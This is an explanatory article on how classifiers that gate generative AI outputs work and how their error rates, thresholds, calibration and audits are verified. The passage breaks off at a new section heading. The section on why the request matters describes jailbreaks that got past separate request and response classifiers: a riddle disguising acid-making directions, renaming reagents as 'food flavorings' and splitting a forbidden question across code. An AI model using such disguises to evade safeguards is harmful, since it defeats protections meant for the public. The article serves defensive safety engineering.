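# Verifying learned content classifiers that gate generative AI outputs

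## What an output gate is and how it reaches a decision

An output gate is an automatic check between a generative AI model and its users or the public. The gate checks every text, image or recording the model produces, then releases it, blocks it or sends the request elsewhere. Companies that run chatbots and image generators also train their models to decline harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods not robust enough by themselves in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their employer, Google DeepMind, runs separate classifiers alongside its Gemini models. Output gates usually use a learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely content is to break a policy.

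*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) distinguishes matching, which compares an item with a library of known items, from prediction, which infers an item's nature from patterns learned on other items. A learned classifier can therefore flag content that nobody has seen before, which a matching filter cannot do, but it can be wrong about that content.

### From the written policy to an action

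A gate's decision starts with a written policy, which names the categories of forbidden content and defines the limits of each. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of classifiers from the developers of the Qwen language models, lists eight categories for outputs, including violence, personal data and copyright violation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example from chemistry, where the company's model Claude should help with college homework but not with synthesising the most tightly restricted chemicals. Developers label the training examples according to the policy. The policy also determines what counts as an error, because a block is wrong only if the policy permits the content.

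The classifier then turns the answer into a number. Most classifiers first compute a raw score, or logit, which can take any value, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The gate flags the answer when the result exceeds a threshold θ:

flag if σ(z) > θ

The threshold is a setting outside the classifier, so the operator can change it without retraining. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

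The operator also decides what happens to a flagged answer. The simplest action is to block it. Another is fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires on a request to Fable 5, the system re-routes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability and is therefore less useful to a malicious user. Opus 5 has its own gate, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the service sends some higher-risk requests there to a weaker model and blocks others outright. With *SentGuard* (2026), a design that checks text sentence by sentence, the system can stop the generation, replace the rest with a refusal, or let the model continue with high-level safety information only. A service that can delay an output may also send it to a human reviewer. Shenkman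 and colleagues argue that automated tools should seldom operate without human review somewhere in the system.

A block by the gate is different from a refusal by the generating model, though the user may not be able to tell which occurred. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, developers receive both events under the label "refusal", and a second field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. A tester who counts refusals without checking that field will combine the errors of two separate systems.

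### Four counts and the rates built on them

In an example with invented numbers, a gate processes 10,000 outputs, and careful reviewers then label each one against the policy. Each output falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| | Gate flags it | Gate passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
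| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating content that the gate flags, here 80/100 = 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of violating content that it misses, 20/100 = 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it flags, 198/9,900 = 2%. Precision is the share of flagged content that violates the policy, 80/278, or about 29%. About seven in ten flags are mistakes, even though the gate flags only 2% of acceptable outputs, because prevalence, the share of all outputs that violate the policy, is only 1% in the table. If prevalence fell further, precision would fall too, even with the same gate. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that the gate flags, rightly or wrongly, 278/10,000 = 2.78%.

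Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.8% here. A gate that passed everything would reach 99%. Shenkman and colleagues note that terrorist propaganda is so rare that an algorithm could label every item "not extreme" and be right at least 99.9% of the time. They recommend precision and recall instead of accuracy. Many test reports combine the two into an F1 score, the harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The F1 score for the table is 0.42.

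F1 is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it doesn't show whether a classifier errs more through false positives or false negatives. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on about 10,000 labelled pictures and examined the errors on hateful images in more detail. Q16, a small specialised classifier, had a false-positive rate of 16.6% and a false-negative rate of 30.6%. GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model that accepts both images and text, had rates of 42.5% and 14.4%. Q16 had the better F1 score, 0.533 against 0.423, but an operator mainly concerned with catching hateful images would have reason to prefer GPT-4V.

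The table also assumes a correct label for each of the 9,722 outputs that the gate let through, which live services rarely have. An operator can easily count flags and can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of them. Estimating recall requires searching for violations among the outputs that passed, and when violations are rare, that means reading a lot of acceptable material to find a few misses. Most recall estimates therefore come from labelled test sets, and they inherit whatever is unrepresentative about those sets.

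### The Stable Diffusion filter

Hugging Face (2023), a company that distributes open models, has published the short safety filter code for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The filter runs after the generator has finished a picture. An image encoder called CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings, and so do pictures and the phrases that describe them. The filter then measures how close the picture's embedding e is to each of 20 stored concept embeddings. Qu and colleagues give "nude" and "sex" as examples of the concepts. The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length one, which is larger when they point in more similar directions.

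Every concept k has its own threshold θ_k, and the filter computes

score_k = cos(e, c_k) − θ_k + a

where c_k is the concept's embedding and a is an adjustment that starts at zero. Seventeen of the concepts can block a picture, and a positive score on any one of them is enough. The other three, which the code calls "special care" concepts, cannot block anything alone. A positive score on one of these raises a to 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all seventeen blocking thresholds by 0.01. Suppose that a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a blocking concept whose threshold is 0.200. Its score is −0.005 and it passes. If the same picture also triggers a special-care concept, the score becomes +0.005 and the filter blocks it. (Qu and colleagues describe closeness to any of the 20 concepts as sufficient for a block, which is a little broader than what the code does.) One version of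 the code then sets every pixel of a flagged picture to zero, so that the user receives a black image. The programmers note in a comment that a larger starting value for a would make the filter stronger and would also block more benign images.

The filter compares each picture with a fixed list of concepts, not known pictures, so a new image can still trigger it. Whether it does depends on what CLIP learned in training about which images and words belong together. The list is short, which limits what the filter can catch. Qu and colleagues evaluated it only on sexual content, the one category of the eleven in their taxonomy of unsafe images that they considered it to cover. The code receives the finished picture but not the prompt that produced it.

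### Guard models

Twenty embeddings cannot express a policy with exceptions and definitions. A guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to act as a classifier, can take the policy itself as part of its input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta developed an early guard model, described in *Llama Guard* (2023), after finding the existing moderation services unsuitable. Each service enforced one fixed policy, and none distinguished the risks in what a user asks from those in what an AI system answers.

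Llama Guard's input has four parts: numbered categories with plain descriptions of what is and is not safe in each, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required format for the verdict. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Each of the two words is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as its first token can therefore serve as the score, and an operator can set a threshold on it. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the request "safe" and the response "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.

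A guard model needs to apply the supplied policy even when it differs from the policies seen in training, so Inan and colleagues altered some of their training examples. In some, they deleted categories from the policy that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". The same text could therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, and the model had to use the supplied policy to label both correctly. The data set contained only 13,997 annotated prompts and responses, and the team kept a quarter of them for evaluation.

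Qwen3Guard, a later guard model, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe for content on which reasonable policies differ. The gate treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, which gives the operator something like a threshold with two settings. The Qwen Team assigned the label automatically. They had noticed that the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affected how tolerant the classifier was, so they trained one strict and one lenient classifier on half of the data, ran both on the other half, and marked as controversial whatever the two disagreed about. The label therefore records disagreement between two versions of a classifier, which may not match disagreement among people.

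WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies in one pass whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It gives a yes or no for each but no calibrated score, according to Mozilla.ai's WildGuard documentation, so an operator who finds it too strict has no threshold to raise. Unlike the image filter, guard models can also fail by producing text that the surrounding software cannot interpret. Mozilla.ai's software treats a missing verdict as a block, which is cautious but turns every formatting failure on an acceptable output into a false positive.

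### A cascade that scores text while the model writes it

Chatbots display their answers as they generate them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* criticises earlier open guard models for needing the complete answer first, because by then the user may have read the harmful part. A streaming gate scores the text as it is generated. Usually, an output counts as unsafe if the gate triggers at any point, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies this rule in its comparison of several streaming gates. Under this rule, longer answers give the gate more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 1,000 positions in an acceptable answer carried an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, about 9.5% of such answers would trigger the gate. Neighbouring positions are far from independent in practice, but longer answers still carry a greater risk of false alarms, which is the reason for several choices in the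 design below.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the streaming gate that Anthropic developed to keep Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, its successive layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the model needs anyway to choose the next token. The probe joins the activations of all layers at position t into one vector ψ_t, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid:

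p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here W holds the learned weights, b is the constant, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to position t. Calculating p_t takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

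Scores for single tokens are noisy, and under the any-point rule one stray spike would block an innocent answer. During training the probe therefore works with the average logit over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) × [z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)], where z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Cunningham and colleagues set M to 16. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1), where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older scores lose weight. This requires storing only one number instead of the last sixteen scores.

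The harder problem in training is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every position. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one goes on to weapons instructions and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. A standard loss function, which penalises errors equally at all positions, pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because the same text is labelled 1 in half of the cases. The right score for that paragraph is low.

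Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the positions. The loss L for an exchange with label y and T tokens is

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over t from M to T

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ), where the sum runs over all positions s from M to T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability: −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team used τ = 1, which gives a position with a smoothed score of +4 about 3,000 times the weight of a position at −4. In the harmful exchange, the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score once the instructions begin. In the innocent exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate for a gate where one flag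 cuts off everything that follows. Weights based on the absolute value of the score would be unsuitable because they would penalise the probe for confidently scoring the harmful exchange's opening as harmless. The team also trained probes without the smoothing, without the weighting and without either, and each version let through more attacks than the full method.

When the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, the system escalates the exchange to its second stage, a larger classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its model Claude Haiku 4.5. A decision then follows from a weighted sum of the two logits:

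z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the larger classifier −3, the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and with a final threshold at zero the answer would continue. Because a first-stage flag only triggers a closer check, the system can tolerate many false positives from the probe. In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the cascade misses everything the probe misses.

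The final sum keeps the probe's score because the two parts tend to fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found a lower correlation between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers of different sizes. In the experiments behind the design, they chose the mixing weight that performed best on the test set, which somewhat overstates the combination's performance, though equal weights did nearly as well. Kramár and colleagues use a different cascade for requests to Gemini. Requests that score below the probe's lower threshold pass, the probe's flag is final for those above its upper threshold, and only those in between go to a language model for a verdict.

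### Why the request matters

An earlier version of Anthropic's gate used one classifier for requests and another for responses, and neither received the other's input. Attackers exploited this separation. In one of the paper's examples, the user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that point to hydrogen and salt. The chatbot answers in the same language, giving directions for making hydrochloric acid that read like whimsical prose to anyone who hasn't seen the riddle. Anthropic also mentions a simpler trick, in which users got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

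A gate that receives only the response will make some errors however good its classifier becomes. Suppose the same response is harmless as an answer to a question about cooking but dangerous as an answer to a question in code. The gate receives identical input in both cases, so it must return the same score and will be wrong in one of them at any threshold. A gate that also receives the request has different inputs and can tell the two cases apart.

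Conversely, a gate that checks only the request can miss an attack. Attackers scattered the words of a forbidden question across functions in long code and told the model to assemble the question and answer it. The fragments look harmless until the model starts to put them together in its response.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first, then rescores the response together with the request as each new batch of tokens arrives. The linear probe automatically takes the request into account, since a model's activations at any point in its answer depend on all the preceding text. In the team's trials with human attackers, the exchange classifier cut the rate of serious breaches by more than half but used about 50% more computation than the older pair. Some disguised text, such as text in base64, a standard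 encoding, can be decoded without the request.

A gate can use the request as context and still classify only the output. *SentGuard* gives its guard model the user's question and the unfinished answer, and instructs it to assess only the answer. A responsible answer to a dangerous question should then pass, and blocking it because of the question would be a false positive.

### What it means to verify a gate

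Verifying a gate means producing evidence for a stated error rate on specified content, at a specified threshold and against a specified adversary. The error rate is hard to interpret if any of the other three is missing. Kramár and colleagues report only on requests, but their error measurements would work equally well for outputs. They track nine error rates for each classifier. Four are false-positive rates, measured on ordinary short prompts, short prompts that resemble attacks, harmless multi-turn conversations and random long prompts. Five are false-negative rates, measured on short attacks, multi-turn attacks, attacks inside long texts, known jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by an automated system. They also set the threshold on a different kind of data from the test data, so that the test does not reward a threshold tailored to it.

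Two gates are comparable only at matched thresholds, since any gate can improve its recall by flagging more. Before comparing their probes with other classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then counted the attacks that got through. They counted a conversation as defended if the gate fired at any point, which they concede may understate the attackers' success, since some harmful text may have appeared before the flag.

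The adversary is the hardest of the four to state accurately. A low miss rate on old jailbreaks is evidence of how the gate handles those jailbreaks, but not of how it handles someone who can query it, see what it blocks and try again. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt in this way.

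## Setting the threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

Suppose a gate checks 1,000,000 outputs, 0.1% of which violate the policy, and its current threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The gate catches 950 of the 1,000 violating outputs and misses 50, but it also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Precision is 950/5,945, or about 16%, so roughly five blocks in six are mistakes.

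Whether this is a good threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a miss were no worse than a wrong block, the service would do better without the gate, since the gate makes 5,045 errors and releasing everything would make only 1,000. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the errors with the gate are equivalent to 4,995 + 50 × 200 = 14,995 wrong blocks, compared with 200,000 without it. The gate breaks even when a miss is about 5.3 times as bad as a wrong block (4,995/950).

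### The cost rule

Take a single output that violates the policy with probability p. If the gate blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block, because a block does damage only when the output was acceptable. If the gate releases it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

When C_miss is 200 times C_block, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the gate should block even an output that is 99% likely to be acceptable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

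Elkan also shows that only the ratio of the costs affects the decision. The operator therefore has to decide how many wrong blocks are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, but doesn't need to put a money value on that answer. The cost of a wrong block includes more than the lost answer. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model for a local language context, reports that false positives in the field raised maintenance costs.

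The ratio can vary with the content, just as the bank's loss from fraud varies with the size of the payment. If missing weapons instructions is as bad as 200 wrong blocks, and missing mild profanity is as bad as 4, the thresholds are 0.5% for weapons instructions and 20% for mild profanity.

An operator can easily get the ratio wrong by counting the same thing twice. Elkan found this kind of error in the cost table of a public data set on German loan applicants. The table listed a cost of one unit for refusing a good customer and zero for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. The unit stood for lost profit, which should have been entered as a gain from approving the loan. Likewise, an operator who counts a useful answer as a benefit when it is released should not also count it as a loss when it is blocked.

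The rule applies to the outputs nearest the threshold, not to precision, which is an average over everything the gate flags. If a lower threshold raised recall to 98% and the false-positive rate to 2%, the gate would catch 30 more violations and wrongly block 14,985 more acceptable outputs, about 500 for each extra catch. At a cost ratio of 200, the total cost would rise from 14,995 to 23,980. Only 0.2% of the newly flagged outputs would violate the policy, which is below the 0.5% needed to justify flagging them.

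### How a fallback moves the threshold

C_block is the cost of whatever the gate does to an acceptable output. If a flagged request goes to a weaker model, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, the user still gets an answer. Suppose this is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, and the weaker model could do no harm. The threshold would then fall from 0.5% to 0.1/200.1, or about 0.05%.

A weaker model can usually do some harm, though. If a violating request still costs 20 units on average after the fallback, the fallback saves 180 units instead of 200, and the threshold becomes 0.1/180.1, still only about 0.06%. Refusing outright costs 0.9 units more than the fallback if the request is acceptable and saves 20 if it is not, so it is the better choice above 0.9/20.9, or about 4.3%. An operator with these costs would release below the first threshold, use the fallback between the two and refuse above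 the second. The flag rate would be higher than with refusals alone, so a rise in that rate after a fallback is added does not mean that users are worse off.

### Calibrated scores

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, so the classifier's scores must be calibrated, meaning that among outputs scored at s, a fraction s violate the policy. Of 10,000 outputs with a score of 0.5%, for example, about 50 should be violations. A classifier can rank outputs well without being calibrated, since halving every score from a calibrated classifier would keep the order the same but make the probabilities wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) draws the same distinction for guard models, some of which rank well but are poorly calibrated.

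The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers group predictions into bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that the models tended to be overconfident.

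ECE is too coarse for a threshold near 0.5%. A violation score of 0.5% means 99.5% confidence that the output is acceptable. With ten equal-width bins, that prediction shares a bin with every other prediction above 90%, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. A low ECE therefore doesn't establish that about 0.5% of the outputs scored at 0.5% are violations.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T fitted on labelled data. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared content moderators on seven public test sets and found that this correction changed none of their verdicts. The moderators chose the likelier of two answers, which sets the threshold at 50%, or a logit of zero, and dividing a logit by a positive constant never changes its sign. At a threshold of 0.5%, the correction can change many decisions. Suppose an overconfident classifier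 needs T = 3 and gives some output a logit of −9. The raw score is about 0.01%, so the gate releases the output. The corrected logit is −3, a probability of 4.7%, which is more than nine times the threshold.

Prevalence matters as well. Many test sets are about half violations, and a classifier calibrated on such a set will overstate the risk in live traffic. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

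odds_live = odds_test × [π_live/(1 − π_live)] / [π_test/(1 − π_test)]

where π is the prevalence in each setting. A score of 90% on the balanced test set means odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds become 9/999, a probability of 0.9%. Working backwards, the 0.5% threshold corresponds to a score of about 83% from this classifier. So the cost rule can call for a high cut-off on the scores that the software reports, even when the cut-off on true probabilities is tiny. The correction assumes that only the proportions change, and that violating and acceptable outputs each look the same in both settings.

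Many guard models use a default threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, criticises this default because two of the three guard models in its threshold comparison had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. However, the threshold that maximises F1 on that test set need not minimise the cost of errors for a service.

An operator whose scores rank outputs well but are poorly calibrated can search for the threshold directly by labelling a sample, adjusting its proportions to match the live prevalence, and adding up the cost of the errors at each candidate threshold. Elkan recommends an empirical search when a classifier's probabilities are too extreme. But the search needs a range of scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before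 its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When Na limited the false-positive rate to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Fixing one error rate instead

Many operators can't say how many wrong blocks a miss is worth. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, note that assigning such costs is sometimes difficult or even immoral. The Neyman-Pearson approach avoids the question by setting a limit α on one error rate and making the other as low as possible:

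minimise the miss rate, subject to a false-positive rate of at most α

The roles can also be reversed, with a limit on misses. The idea comes from hypothesis testing, where the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best rule puts a threshold on a likelihood ratio. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) extends this to classifiers. For a gate, the ratio is how common such an output is among violations, divided by how common it is among acceptable outputs. It rises and falls with p, so both approaches put a threshold on the same ranking and differ only in how they choose its position.

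*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, uses a variant that chooses the threshold with the best F1 score among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It describes this limit as roughly the point where users tire of false alarms and start to ignore or bypass the filter. In the example of a million outputs, a 1% rate would mean 9,990 wrong blocks, so even a gate that caught all 1,000 violations would have a precision of only 9%.

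Meeting the limit on a sample does not ensure that the gate will meet it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets and, on each, picked the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate was within a 5% limit. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half of the cases. Their remedy leaves a safety margin. Applied to misses, it requires scoring n violating items that played no part in training and choosing a threshold that misses m of them, with m small enough that

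Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to m, is at most δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and δ is the accepted risk that the true miss rate exceeds α. With 500 items and both α and δ at 5%, the operator can allow at most 16 misses in the sample, fewer than the 25 that make up 5% of 500.

The Neyman-Pearson approach suits an operator with an outside constraint, such as a contract that caps wrong blocks. It requires neither calibrated scores nor a known prevalence, because each error rate is measured within one class of output. For the same reason, it ignores changes in prevalence that should affect the decision. If a wave of abuse raised prevalence in the example from 0.1% to 1%, a 0.5% limit on false positives would keep the threshold where it was while misses rose from 50 to 500. At a cost ratio of 200, the errors would cost 104,950 units, compared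 with 59,800 at the lower threshold, which had cost more when prevalence was 0.1%. The cost rule would move the threshold if the operator noticed the change and updated the probabilities.

A limit also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block, even if nobody states it. In the original example, an operator who relaxes the limit from 0.5% to 2% accepts 500 more wrong blocks for each extra catch. That number is worth working out before choosing a limit.

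Sometimes no single threshold keeps both error rates acceptably low. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, propose two thresholds with an undecided zone between them. Their method limits both error rates among the items it decides, and leaves as few items undecided as it can. They tested it on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, with a target of 25%. A standard Neyman-Pearson classifier kept one error rate below the target but left the other far above it, while the new method's error rates centred below 25% for both classes. A gate could send its undecided outputs to a reviewer or a larger classifier, much as the cascade for Gemini does with requests. The guarantee holds when the proportion of violations changes, but it assumes that the violations themselves stay similar, which is no longer true if an attacker finds a new way to disguise them.

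### Summary scores that hide the operating point

Accuracy weights both errors equally, so with calibrated scores it is highest at a threshold of 50%, about a hundred times the threshold that the cost rule gives here.

F1 ignores correct releases, but it depends heavily on prevalence. The example gate has an F1 score of 0.27 on live traffic. With the same error rates, it would score 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of violating and acceptable items. F1 can also favour the wrong threshold. Suppose a stricter standard for flagging lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.02%. Wrong blocks fall to about 200, so F1 on live traffic rises to 0.67. But misses rise to 400, and at a cost ratio of 200 the total cost is more than five times as high as before.

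The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not involve a threshold at all. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random violating item scores higher than a random acceptable one. Most of that area lies at false-positive rates that no public service would tolerate. Compare two invented classifiers:

| | Recall at 0.5% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | AUC | Lowest cost in the example |
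|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 95.2% | 0.972 | 14,995 |
| Classifier B | 50% | 100% | 0.985 | 49,950 |

B has the higher AUC, but its errors cost more than three times as much, even at its best threshold. (Both AUCs are calculated by joining the known points of each curve with straight lines.)

AUC can also stay nearly constant while a deployed gate's false-positive rate rises. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that check prompts by reading a language model's activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison where the rate changed this way. The update had shifted the scores of harmful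 and harmless prompts together, which preserved their ranking but meant the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored that rate without new labels.

Some summary scores imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guard classifiers, defines one "optimal" threshold by the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Maximising this index minimises total cost when a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a wrong block, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that ratio is 999. The threshold may suit an operator who puts the ratio near 1,000, but it is too low for one who puts it at 200.

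Hu makes the costs explicit with the formula

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where FA is the false-positive rate, Miss the miss rate and λ the cost of a miss relative to a wrong block. Which moderator is cheapest changes with both π and λ. The formula is also useful for a comparison that Hu leaves out, with no moderator at all. At π = 0.1% and λ = 200, the rates that Hu measured for the language model Qwen2.5-32B give R = 0.203, those for OLMo-2-7B give 0.206, and releasing everything gives 0.200. Neither would be worth running at its default threshold. Hu's test sets include acceptable items that writers designed to look harmful, so false positives in ordinary traffic would probably be rarer.

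### How many test items a claim needs

If a gate's true error rate is ε, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no errors in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a miss rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 violating items, all caught, and supporting a false-positive rate under 0.05% takes about 6,000 acceptable items, none flagged. Tong and colleagues give the exact form, n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), as the smallest sample from which their method can set a threshold. With δ = 0.05 and α set to each of these rates, it gives 299 and 5,990.

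*Beyond Red-Teaming* also describes a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score among all known harmful items so that it misses none of them. If those items are new to the classifier and typical of live violations, the rule of three supports a true miss rate below 1% with 300 items, but only below about 10% with 30.

These are minimum sizes, and a good gate can fail a test this small. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% satisfies a claim of "under 1%", but it would get through 300 items without a miss only about 22% of the time. After a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need around 475 items to support the same claim. The items also have to be independent, because testing 300 rewordings of one jailbreak reveals little about how the gate handles other jailbreaks.

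Violating items are harder to obtain than non-violating ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 300 in live traffic would mean reading about 300,000 random outputs, so testers usually write or collect them separately.

### Auditing what the gate released

The gate in the example released 994,055 outputs, 50 of them misses. A random audit of 10,000 released outputs would contain 0.5 misses on average, and about 60% of such audits would find none. Finding none would be weak evidence of a low miss rate because, by the rule of three, it is consistent with a rate of up to 0.03% among released outputs, or about 300 misses and a recall of only 76%.

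Sampling by score finds more misses for the same effort. Reviewers read a large share of the outputs that scored just below the threshold and a small share of the rest. Each miss they find then counts as 1/r misses, where r was that output's chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1/r_i, summed over the misses found

Suppose 20,000 released outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 40 of the 50 misses. Reviewers read 8,000 of these outputs, so r is 0.4 and each miss they find has a weight of 2.5. They should find about 16 misses, which gives the correct estimate of 40. They spend the other 2,000 reviews on the remaining 974,055 outputs, where each miss they find has a weight of 487. Only about 2% of audits would find any of the 10 misses there. The estimated total is right on average, but most audits will put it near 40 and a few will put it above 500.

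Leaving out the sampling weights can make a poor detector look excellent. In *DIFFUSIONDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, and their estimate of the detector's recall fell from 97% to 30% once they corrected for the sampling.

Sampling by score works best when misses score close to the threshold, and works poorly for violations that score far below it. Finding no violations in a sample of 2,000 low-scoring outputs still allows a miss rate of 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 misses, a looser bound than the purely random audit gives. Operators therefore have reason to keep a sizeable random portion in every audit. They can also select outputs by the score of a second classifier, which may fail on different content.

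### Repeated checks on one output

The error rates so far count one decision per output. A streaming gate makes many, and any one of them can stop the answer. If each check on an acceptable answer has an independent probability q of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5% and an output has 30 sentences, this is 14%. If every acceptable output in the example had 30 sentences, the gate would wrongly interrupt about 139,000 of them instead of 4,995. Keeping the rate for whole answers at 0.5% would require a rate per sentence of about 0.017%, or one in 6,000.

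Na's own guard model, ResponseGuard, checks an answer after each sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Ten independent checks with a false-positive rate of 3.3% each would produce the same 28.5%. Neighbouring checks are rarely independent, so the formula, which assumes independence, tends to overstate the false-positive rate per answer. The true rate lies between q, the rate for a single check, and n × q, where n is the number of checks. Testers can measure it directly by running complete answers through the gate and counting each answer once.

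Misses also compound when a user can retry. If each attempt at a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of passing the gate, a user would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

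## What labelled test sets show about guard models

A labelled test set is a fixed collection of prompts, answers or images, each with a verdict. The tester runs the guard on every item and counts how often it disagrees with the label. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results depend on who chose the items, who labelled them and what policy the labellers followed.

### How a test set is built

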